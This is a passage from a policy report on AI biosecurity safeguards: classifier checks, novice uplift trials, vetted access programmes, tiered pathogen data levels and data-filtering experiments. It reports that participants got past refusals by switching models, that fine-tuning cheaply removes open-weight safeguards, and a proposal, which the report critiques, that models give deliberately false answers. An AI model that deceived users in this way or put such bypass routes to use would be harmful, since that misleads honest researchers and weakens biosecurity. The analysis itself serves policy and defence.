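Mahato paired each of two models with each of three later checks and tested the six combinations on the benign and dual-use prompts from RefusalBench. Two combinations met targets he had set in advance, with selectivities of 51.1 and 55.3 points. Judged by the final results alone, both checks appeared to work.

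Both successful combinations used Claude Opus 4.5. Before either check ran, Anthropic's system had already refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones, which gives a selectivity of 55.3 points (100% − 44.7%). The check for certain text features stopped nothing more. The other check, which used a Gemini model as a moderator, stopped two more benign prompts and so lowered the selectivity by 4.3 points. No dual-use prompts reached either check, so the experiment couldn't show whether the checks would have detected them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the provider contributed no selectivity, the same two checks added 2.1 and 6.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

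A later check also can't restore an answer that the provider has refused. Mahato tried the two checks on 104 new pairs of prompts, each with one request that a model should answer and one it should refuse. He had set out to stop no more than 20% of the harmless requests. Anthropic's system alone stopped 31 of the 104 harmless requests, or about 30%, so no setting of a later check could have met that limit. Similarly, if a university built an app on Claude and hired its own biologists to review held answers, they couldn't release anything that Anthropic's filter had blocked.

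Mahato also tested whether AI models could judge what information remained in an answer after a check had edited it. He made controlled changes to answers and asked the models to identify the direction of each change. When they scored several criteria at once, they were right 36% to 59% of the time, below the 90% he required. They did better when asked about one criterion at a time. So a record that a check "redacted" an answer doesn't prove that the dangerous part is gone, and someone still has to read the text.

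Independent experts have not confirmed the labels on the 104 pairs, and the results come from a few models and checks. Mahato makes no claim about production classifiers such as Anthropic's, or about whether any of these safeguards reduce biological risk.

### Did safeguards stop novices?

Sending fixed prompts to a model doesn't show what happens when a person can rephrase a question, try another model and keep going for hours. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with AI models. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computer-based task with or without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and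 several versions of Claude.

Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised participants' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. On one long virology task, where every participant received the key scientific paper, AI made no clear difference. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

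Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. One reason may be that participants could switch between models. In the BioTIER test, o3 refused about 73% of the dangerous prompts, while the Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12%. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter protections partway through the study.

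The 89.6% figure is less solid than the accuracy results. It comes from an analysis, largely by AI models, of what participants wrote about their work, and someone who easily got around a refusal might not have mentioned it. Many of the tasks were test questions with a list of possible answers, which may be less likely to trigger a safeguard than a request for a procedure. Unlike the people in the laboratory trial, these participants didn't have to do any hands-on work. The study is good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to impede novices at a computer. It can't show how much closer the novices came to being able to cause harm, or how they would fare against the classifiers of late 2026.

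### Would false answers work better than refusals?

Zhang and colleagues also say that plausible but wrong answers often hinder a user more than a refusal does. Malicious users who are refused can rephrase the question or try another model. A convincing false answer could lead them to spend weeks on work that fails, and they might never learn why.

Some of the study's results make this claim plausible. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average, so many would probably have accepted a well-written mistake. But 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. A user with access to several models could also detect a false answer by comparing them. The claim appears in the discussion of the results, and the main study did not compare false answers with refusals experimentally.

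A fair experiment would randomly assign novices to receive either refusals or false answers on the same harmless stand-in task, then measure how many succeeded and how long they took. It would also need to include working scientists, because they would receive most of the false answers. In the earlier example of 100,000 biology questions, the classifier stopped nine harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the company replaced those refusals with false answers, it would mislead about 110 honest people for every malicious one.

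A false answer could lead a vaccine researcher to lose months of work, publish a wrong result or follow unsafe advice in a laboratory, whereas a researcher who is refused at least knows that they have no answer. Once scientists learned that a company gave false answers, they would have to doubt every answer about a sensitive subject, including the correct ones. Deliberate falsehood is also much harder to defend than a labelled fallback. A company has little reason to try it without evidence that it stops many more malicious users than refusal does.

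False answers would also make test results harder to interpret, because Marshall and colleagues count a response as an answer if it contains what the user asked for, even if it is incorrect. A model that misled every attacker would score as badly as one that helped them all.

### Nobody has measured the human reviewers

None of the five studies reports how accurately human reviewers judge flagged biology requests or held answers. Specialists wrote and labelled many of the prompts, but the studies treated their labels as correct rather than testing them. Acelas and colleagues found that experienced DNA screeners were 89% accurate at identifying problems with customers' profiles, but someone could do that well and still misjudge what a page of virology would let a reader do.

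A company could measure its reviewers with the same three scores. It would have to use prompts that its own classifier had flagged, since reviewers see those prompts and they are harder than average. If all 109 cases a day in the earlier example came to reviewers as held answers, even reviewers with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% would wrongly refuse about ten harmless requests a day and release a dangerous answer on most days.

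## Vetted access to more permissive models

A virologist may ask dual-use questions every day, and reviewers who held each answer for review would keep checking the same facts about the same person. With vetted access, the company checks once, in advance, who the researcher is and what the research is for, then lets the researcher use a model that answers more of these questions. If a virologist asked 40 of them a month and each review took 15 minutes, reviewing every answer would take ten hours a month. The company could instead spend ten hours on one thorough check of the virologist's laboratory and save time from the second month onwards.

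Wrongly approving a user is more serious than wrongly releasing one held answer, because the user keeps receiving answers from the more permissive model until someone notices. The company therefore has to keep monitoring users after it approves them, and it needs a way to withdraw their access.

### From exceptions to programmes

Companies began by making exceptions for a few customers. After publishing its safety document for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described a special access programme for select institutions that had service agreements with it, acknowledging that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. After reviewing an institution's biosafety, security and planned use, OpenAI let the models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked some content. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) invited applications for grants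 to study rare diseases and said that projects its biology classifiers blocked might be eligible for exemptions.

Exceptions work for a handful of known projects, but a company with thousands of applicants needs a standard procedure. OpenAI launched its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

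Anthropic took longer. In August, when Fable 5 was still blocking professional biology, the company said it was working with the US government on an access programme for its Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. In September, it still expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon". By mid-November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, apparently the same programme under its public name.

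### How an organisation gets access

Suppose the vaccine researcher's institute wants access to GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a staff member authorised to represent the institute signs in, verifies the organisation, and describes the research and how the institute would use the model. Buying a subscription isn't enough, and one department's approval doesn't cover another, even if both use the same university's email addresses.

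OpenAI then decides what level of access the institute qualifies for. Its requirements are most explicit for a separate programme that covers its ordinary models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A vaccine institute that wanted help with virology would easily meet the last condition. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

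Once an institute has approval to use GPT-Rosalind, a verified owner or administrator of its account still has to accept the terms, acknowledge the price and authorise activation. In large organisations' accounts, the newest model stays off by default for a further two weeks. The institute then gives permission to individual users. A user can hold several roles in the software, and can use GPT-Rosalind if any one of them allows it, even if another has it switched off. An administrator who checks only one role could therefore, by mistake, leave the model open to someone OpenAI never meant to have it.

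After activation, the institute may use the ordinary models only for the kinds of research in its approved application, which can include vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching. It must tell OpenAI if anything important in the application changes. If OpenAI becomes concerned, it can at its sole discretion demand further assurances, add conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund. The terms give the institute no right of appeal, so a mistaken suspension could interrupt a project for as long as OpenAI takes to reconsider.

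### Four programmes compared

The table compares two OpenAI tiers for GPT-Rosalind with OpenAI's programme for its ordinary models and Anthropic's programme.

| | Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | GPT-Rosalind Discovery (OpenAI) | GPT-Rosalind Research (OpenAI) | Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a suitable research purpose | Organisations approved for everyday scientific work | Organisations approved separately for frontier biology | Vetted life-science organisations |
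| Models | OpenAI's ordinary models | Rosalind 5.5 | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited group, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Mythos 5.2 |
| Safeguards relaxed | The terms do not list them | The tier has its own safeguards | The tier has its own safeguards, and GPT-6 Rosalind Research refuses less than Astra | Advanced biology that Fable 5.2 blocks |
| Monitoring | The customer names a person to oversee access and reports suspected misuse within 24 hours | Stricter than for Research | Less strict than for Discovery | Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring |
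| Limits on sharing | Use only for purposes in the approved application | Internal work by authorised staff, with no access for outside users | The same as for Discovery | Not stated on Anthropic's product page |

OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, even though Research customers get the more capable models. This is probably because Research customers have passed a more demanding review, so OpenAI relies more on that review and less on monitoring. This makes sense if the review is reliable, but an impostor who passed it would get a more capable model and face less scrutiny.

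Approved customers still get some refusals. GPT-6 Rosalind Research appears to be the model that refused about a third as many questions as Astra on one set about biological risk.

Approval is worth much less to scientists whose work rarely triggers the public model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of long scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and it attributes the difference to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. A physicist would gain almost nothing from being vetted, but a virologist could gain a great deal because Fable passes most of a virologist's requests to a weaker model.

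### Matching the checks to the tool

Companies set their own entry requirements, which may not be in proportion to the risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit NTI, proposes a general rule for AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins. Under this rule, the checks on a user depend on how much the tool could help someone cause harm and whether the user can download it or only use it on the developer's computers.

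| Risk level | Example | Who can download the full model | Who can use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | A model that designs variants of one harmless gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
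| 4 (high) | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

The checks for a hosted version are one level lighter because the developer keeps control. It can record requests, notice when someone asks a general tool for designs related to a dangerous pathogen, and refuse to produce them. The developer loses that control once a user downloads the full version, as with any open-weight model.

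Suppose a student wants the general protein model at level 2, which is a low-risk case. The student can use the hosted version without a check. To download the model, the student gives an email address, which software checks, and shows an affiliation with a university or a relevant group. If the student has only a personal address, a reasonable explanation of the affiliation can be enough. The licence allows the student to share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users.

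The vaccine researcher faces stricter checks for the model at level 4. Even for the hosted version, the developer confirms the researcher's identity through a call or a government document, and looks for publications or other evidence that the researcher belongs to the scientific community. The researcher may also have to complete training on preventing misuse. For a download, the developer also asks for evidence of the project, such as a grant, and can contact a colleague who knows about it. The licence forbids the researcher from sharing the model. Carter and Butchello note that DNA suppliers often vet risky orders even more strictly.

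Google DeepMind already varies its terms by type of access. Anyone can use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structure of proteins, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. The affiliation requirement probably protects the company's commercial interests at least as much as the public, because a university post is weak evidence of what someone will do with the weights.

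Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews, case studies and a workshop with experts, so it reflects informed judgement but has not yet been shown to reduce misuse. Assigning the risk level is the weakest step. They suggest raising the level when a model learned from new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. But there is no established method for setting a level from these factors, and many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. Two laboratories could put similar tools at different levels, and users would go to the one with fewer checks.

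A general chatbot is even harder to assign to a level, because the same model explains how cells divide and could help someone alter a virus. At level 4, students would have to justify asking about cell division, while at level 1 the public would get detailed help with dangerous viruses. The company therefore has to consider the content of each answer as well as the user.

### Matching the checks to the answer

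Wybitul proposes a system for vetting access to sensitive knowledge. Experts divide the knowledge into categories and decide which proof a user needs for each one. When the model writes an answer, the system identifies its category and checks whether the user has provided that proof. If they have, they get the answer; otherwise, the system can refuse and tell them which proof would unlock it.

In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Laboratory protocols for CRISPR gene editing require proof of identity, which commercial services can check for less than $2 per user. Information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The vaccine researcher would therefore need a certificate to get an answer to the antibody question, but would have to show it only once.

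Experts would define the categories by dividing a hazardous activity into the kinds of knowledge it requires. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining, cultivating and purifying it, and using specialised equipment. The experts would judge how often each kind of knowledge serves harmless and harmful purposes, and restrict it accordingly. A user could then have access to one category without the others. This would be more precise than the current programmes, which give an approved user a different model for all their work.

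The company could enforce the categories with ordinary classifiers or with separate models, where the public model never contains the restricted knowledge. Separate models would resist attack best, since no jailbreak can extract what a model doesn't know, but Wybitul considers dozens of versions impractical. The public and vetted versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models are the same model underneath, so someone who gets past the public safeguards may reach much of what the vetting was meant to protect.

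Wybitul also suggests an untested compromise. A developer would remove the restricted knowledge from a model and then train a new version with a small separate module for each category. The virology module, for instance, would activate only for virology, and the system would check the user's permission each time it did. A user who avoided the check by keeping the module inactive would also lose the knowledge inside it. This depends on keeping virology out of the rest of the model, which may be difficult because virology overlaps so much with ordinary cell biology and immunology.

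### Can anyone sort the content reliably?

How a question is categorized depends heavily on who defines the categories. Wybitul puts the subject of the antibody question in the highest-risk category, but OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent and the BioTIER test would probably both allow an answer. A researcher who needed a certificate to get a fact taught in an immunology course would reasonably find the system absurd.

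Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists both controlled chemicals and the ingredients for making them, as evidence that sorting can work. But biological ideas are harder to list than chemicals because the same idea can appear in many different answers. Wybitul also acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist of pieces that are all needed for harmless work. The experts would then have to choose between restricting access to ordinary science and leaving all the pieces available to an attacker.

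Good categories help only if the software can recognise what belongs in them, and OpenAI's monitor and the systems in BioSecBench-Refusal often failed to do so in hard cases. A classifier that misses a dangerous answer won't trigger the request for a certificate, while one that flags alarming words will require a certificate from a student with a harmless question.

Wybitul estimates that even a very crude system, which required proof for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of requests. Users would have to provide the proof only once. Biologists would send most of the affected requests, so the low average, though reassuring for a company, doesn't show how much the system would disrupt their work. It would be a minor nuisance for biologists who could get the proof in an afternoon, but those whose country issued no certificate that served as proof would lose the tool for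 much of their work.

### Do credentials predict intent?

Wybitul argues that a company can offer verification without reducing safety if it asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, because honest users gain an option and strict checks deter nearly all attackers. Whether this holds depends on how many attackers pass the checks. Suppose 100 malicious users seek dangerous help, and the public model helps 10% of those who try while the permissive model helps 90%. If all 100 apply for access and the company wrongly approves ten, nine of those ten get help from the permissive model, and nine of the other 90 get help from the public model. In total, 18 attackers get help, compared with 10 if the company had offered only the public model.

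The company could offset this by making the public model stricter, because honest researchers would no longer depend on it. If the public model then helped only 2% of malicious users, the total would be about 11, close to where it started. If the company also wrongly approved only two applicants rather than ten, the total would fall to about four. Vetted access can make the public safer, but only if the company vets well and tightens the public model. A company that does neither mainly makes its product more useful to scientists, which may still be worth the extra risk.

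As with held answers, checking credentials stops impostors better than it stops a trained scientist who hides a harmful purpose. Anthropic never established whether the scientists it blocked meant harm, and the chikungunya request was for help with a grant application. At their highest risk level, Carter and Butchello would ask for a grant and an institution's support. If the institution itself had a harmful aim, its confirmation would make the application for access look stronger.

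Vetting could still have caught these researchers in another way. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, one of them used an automatically generated account and connected through US computers from a region where Claude is unavailable. A video call and an identity check would probably have exposed that, but they would not have stopped a researcher with the same project who applied openly from a permitted country.

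A credential is more useful for holding someone responsible. A researcher who has given a real name and employer can lose both a career and access to the model. Wybitul expects identity checks to help mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a record for investigators. They should discourage a scientist tempted to act alone, but probably not one whose employer or government approves of the work.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

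Insiders are a particular danger because the company has already approved their organisation, and their questions may look like everyone else's. OpenAI's terms for its ordinary models put much of the responsibility on the customer. They describe channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, so that no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. A named member of staff has to watch for insider threats and oversee how colleagues use the models.

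The customer also has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. These reports can give OpenAI information that conversations alone could not, since a laboratory manager may notice that an employee is working on a virus unrelated to any project. But the customer has a reason not to report, because the whole organisation could lose access and the customer may have to pay for harm to third parties. OpenAI could make honest reports more likely by promising to suspend only the person involved when a customer reports promptly and cooperates.

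Vetting doesn't protect against a stolen account, because the thief gets access that was approved for someone else. Carter and Butchello suggest monitoring the number and pattern of requests and rechecking heavy users. This would catch a thief who asked hundreds of questions in a night, but perhaps not one who asked three. The company could also require a physical security key at each login and fresh proof of identity before the most sensitive answers. If a request falls far outside the account's usual research, the company could hold the answer for human review, so that reviewers see only the few requests that the original approval doesn't cover well.

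Sharing an account creates a similar problem even when nothing is stolen. The platform in the chikungunya case, for example, looked to Anthropic like a single customer. OpenAI forbids GPT-Rosalind customers from offering the model to outsiders through a product, an agent or another service. The rule prevents legitimate businesses from using the model to build tools for small laboratories, but without it, one approval could cover hundreds of people OpenAI had never checked.

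### Who gets left out

All four programmes in the table deal with organisations, so an independent researcher has no obvious way to get access. Small laboratories can apply but may struggle to meet the conditions, because a company of three people can't easily separate duties or assign one person to monitor the other two. OpenAI offers a plan with free places for academic laboratories, but only at universities in the United States. An eligible university elsewhere needs a business agreement.

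In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, which principal investigators at academic and non-profit institutions could request for their laboratories. The offer lowered the cost for scientists working in biology and chemistry, but they were still restricted to the Opus models and could not use the best model.

Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that the usual signs of legitimacy also count against new and poorly funded institutions, especially in poorer countries. A new laboratory, for instance, has few publications. Wybitul adds that some countries issue no equivalent of the certificates a company might demand. A strict rule would exclude honest scientists in those countries but admit a malicious one with a post at a famous university.

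Politics can also affect access. Carter and Butchello report that scientists abroad might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation because of their interests. Anthropic developed its programme with the US government, though it isn't a government platform. The company also had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time in 2026, and when export controls ended, it restored access for a set of US organisations. A laboratory overseas could lose a model it depended on without having done anything wrong.

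Several remedies are available:

- **Flexible evidence.** A person reads the application and accepts different kinds of proof, instead of software rejecting anyone without an institutional email address.
- **Local partners.** Wybitul suggests that companies work with regional authorities on equivalent certificates and approve people manually in the meantime.
- **Vouching.** A funder or research network that already knows a laboratory confirms that its work is real. Carter and Butchello give the example of CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development and has promised broad, fair access to its own biological AI tools.
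- **Hosted access.** The developer provides the computing power and a simple interface, which helps laboratories that could never run a large model themselves.

Each of these has a drawback. Manual review is slow, and vouching favours researchers with good connections. An attacker can also look for the most lenient authority or sponsor, so the company would have to check the people who vouch and withdraw their right to vouch if their applicants misused the model.

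A small laboratory could also start with narrower access and closer monitoring, then gain broader access as it built up a record. OpenAI's Discovery tier already offers a less capable model, with stricter monitoring, at a lower level of approval, but only to organisations. An independent researcher could receive detailed answers on one subject, with a reviewer checking a sample of them. This would intrude more on a poor laboratory's privacy than on a rich one's, but many researchers would probably prefer it to having no access. To show whether such measures worked, the company could publish approval rates by country and size of institution. If it approved 80% of large universities and 30% of small laboratories, it would have to explain how much of the gap was due to risk and how much to missing paperwork.

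## Tiered access to pathogen data

Vetted access does little about open-weight models, because people can run them without the developer's permission. Governments and research funders could instead control access to pathogen data, which are the sequences, structures and experimental measurements of disease-causing organisms. AI models for biology learn from such data, so a model trained without certain measurements may never learn to do some dangerous things. In February 2026, researchers proposed sorting new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), from fully open to most restricted.

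### Models that can't be relied on to refuse

A developer can't enforce refusals on an open-weight model, because users can retrain it until it stops refusing. Steph Guerra's team at RAND found such safeguards cheap and easy to remove, and judged that many capable actors could remove them.

SecureBio warns that even the strongest refusals in closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models exist. Developers also release many open-weight models without thorough testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four of the paper's recommended evaluation practices, and most followed none.

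Refusal is even less useful for specialised biological models. Evo 2, for example, was trained on DNA sequences rather than text, and it predicts or generates DNA. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could give it the same sequence without explaining why. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models do not represent intent and cannot refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

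Some developers leave dangerous data out of training. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. If the excluded genomes are publicly available, a user can fine-tune the model on them.

### The five levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, calls for restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping almost everything else open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels of restriction in detail. Doni Bloomfield, a legal scholar at Fordham University, and Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worked on both papers.

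| Level | Data | Who may use it | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores and a record of the stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity | BDL-1 controls, plus hardware security keys, watermarks and alerts shared between institutions |
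| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or resistance to medical countermeasures in virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a specific use | BDL-2 controls, plus a controlled computing environment, decoy records and checks on how the user types |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening beforehand | BDL-3 controls, plus facial recognition and stricter tracking of where data came from |

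The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated. The proposal so far gives little detail on the access conditions and doesn't specify, for example, how screening for BDL-4 would differ from approval for BDL-3.

The rules would apply only to newly created data, so existing public datasets would stay open. BDL-0 would contain the vast majority of biological data. BDL-1 would be broader than the levels above it, because it could include a new sequence from any virus that infects an animal or a plant. The heavy restrictions would begin at those higher levels, with data from experiments that link changes in a virus to changes in what it does.

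No government has to follow the five-level framework. According to the abstract of the Science article, more than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier appeal for a system of data access control, which the article expands on. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework, but their support for the principle doesn't show that they agree with the five levels.

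### One dataset from start to finish

Suppose the vaccine researcher plans to measure how thousands of changes to a virus's surface protein affect whether antibodies can recognise it. The results would help choose a vaccine that keeps working as the virus changes. Someone could also use them to train an AI model to find changes that defeat the vaccine. If the virus belongs to a family likely to infect humans, the results are probably BDL-3 data. They could be BDL-4 if the family has pandemic potential and the variants evade immunity better than natural strains do.

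Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create a Pathogen Data Board, an independent body with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. A researcher would classify a dataset before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board. A committee at the researcher's institution or in the region would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. A researcher who thinks the committee's choice of BDL-4 is too strict could appeal to a neutral body.

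After the experiment, the researcher puts the BDL-3 data in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved users can analyse data without taking a copy. A scientist at another university wants to train a model on the data to predict which changes defeat antibodies. To get access, the scientist proves their identity and describes the project, and both they and their university sign an agreement to use the data only for that project. The scientist may also have to complete biosecurity training.

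Once approved, the scientist sends code to the data. The code runs on isolated machines with no inbound internet connection, and the scientist can install only permitted software. The environment provides only the variables the project needs. A person checks the results before they leave the environment and might release a table of the model's accuracy but withhold a list of the most effective changes.

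The trained model probably has to stay in the same environment as the data, because its weights can carry much of what it learned from the data. Users would then need access to that environment. This closes the gap left by open-weight models, but it also removes one of their main benefits, because other scientists could no longer freely test and adapt the model.

The system logs what the scientist does and flags odd behaviour, such as a sudden rise in downloads or a login from an unexpected country. It may also contain decoys, which are fake records that legitimate work would rarely touch, each with a subtle biological impossibility. Several of the other controls are immature. Watermarks that trace a leak to its source are hard to preserve once someone edits the data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the problem of masking data throughout a research project is unsolved and may be impossible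 to solve.

The board would revisit its rules regularly. If later studies showed that measurements like these added nothing to what models learn from public sequences, the board could move the dataset down to BDL-1 or BDL-0. Moving open data to a stricter level is much less useful, because people may already have copies. This is a reason to start with the stricter level in doubtful cases, though a board that always did so would restrict far more than a narrow set of data.

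### Lessons from human genetic data

Scientists already apply for access to sensitive human genetic data. The best-known example is dbGaP, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that links people's genetic data to information about their health. An NIH committee reviews each request, mainly to check that the planned research fits what the participants consented to. Guerra cites managed access to human genome data as a precedent for biosecurity because it protects the data without shutting out legitimate research.

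Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to consider a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions appear arbitrary or aimed at lines of research that the committee dislikes, and an appeal is difficult or impossible. The BDL proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and neutral appeals to address these complaints. However, it does not specify how long the deadlines would be, and a deadline does little good if a committee has too few people to meet it.

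A committee that reviews pathogen data would also have a harder judgement to make than the NIH committee, which can compare a project with the participants' consent form. If participants agreed only to cancer research, a study of intelligence is clearly outside the limit. There is no consent form for a virus, so the pathogen committee would have to decide how much the data would improve an AI model and what someone might do with the result.

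The consequences of a leak differ too. NIH's standard agreement requires users to report a breach within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency can suspend their access. These measures limit the damage when the main danger is that someone identifies a participant. With pathogen data, one leaked copy could be used to fine-tune any number of open-weight models, and suspending the person who leaked it would not undo that. The upper BDLs therefore rely on preventing copies rather than punishing misuse.

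Trusted research environments have a good record in health research. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets researchers study patient records in England without exporting them. But training a large AI model needs far more computing power than the statistical analyses these environments mostly run.

### Does withholding data weaken a model?

Restricting data is worthwhile only if models do worse without it. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* by giving Evo 2 some of the data its developers had withheld. They collected the genomes of 122 harmful viruses that infect humans, fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on 110 of them and kept the other 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 viruses that infect only bacteria.

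They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next letter of a sequence. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. They also tested whether each version could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies, though none of the versions had been trained on that virus. They scored this test with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

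| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the 110 genomes | Median perplexity on the 12 withheld genomes | AUROC for escape mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 | No better than guessing |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 | No better than guessing |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of humans | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The original model was barely better than guessing on human viruses, so the exclusion seems to have worked. Fine-tuning cut perplexity by 44% on the genomes it used but by only 7% on the withheld ones, so most of the improvement was specific to the viruses in the fine-tuning data.

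Even that small improvement is uncertain. On the 12 withheld genomes, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. To save computing power, Black and colleagues had also shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once, from a million letters to 4,096. This may have damaged the original model, in which case any fine-tuning might help a little. It may also mean that a better-equipped group could recover more. Black and colleagues tested only prediction, not the generation of new viral sequences.

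The retrained Evo 2's AUROC of 0.59 is weak for anyone who wants to design a virus. EVEscape, a specialised tool from 2023, scored 0.8 on the same task, so it would be more useful to an attacker interested in escape mutations.

This experiment couldn't show how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had left the viruses in its training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) answered that question for protein language models by training pairs of them from scratch, one with viral proteins and one without. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, and the larger ones were also worse at predicting the effects of mutations. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

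The gap grew with model size. From the smallest models to the largest, those trained without viral data improved only 36% as much at predicting viral mutations as those trained with it, but 99% as much on other proteins. If this pattern continues, withholding data will matter more for future models than it does now.

Excluding proteins from the training data was cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. For language models, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering dual-use biology out of the training text withstood more tampering than earlier safeguards had, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering for under $100.

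Filtering may also leave harmful knowledge in a model's internal layers, where common techniques can recover it, according to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo 2 by examining its internal layers as well as its output.

These results support controlling data more than trusting developers to filter it, because an attacker can reverse the filtering for $80, but only with the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues also found that when they removed data on only some virus families, performance fell mostly on those families. A model trained on public data about many viruses may therefore still perform poorly on a family whose data is controlled.

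The results warrant caution, partly because the study trained each model only once and used a single design. In one test of the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, also accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss, while some other families showed almost none. The study measured skill with viral proteins, and there is no established method for estimating the risk of harm from that skill.

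The experiments also tested mainly the least restricted kind of viral data, the genomes and protein sequences that belong in BDL-1. The strictest levels are for measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these measurements are especially important because a virus's behavior in a body is hard to predict from its genome alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and EVEscape reached 0.8 with sequences and predicted structural information. If sequences prove sufficient for predicting how viruses behave, the levels would have to change, and much of the important data would already be public.

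### What would have happened in January 2020?

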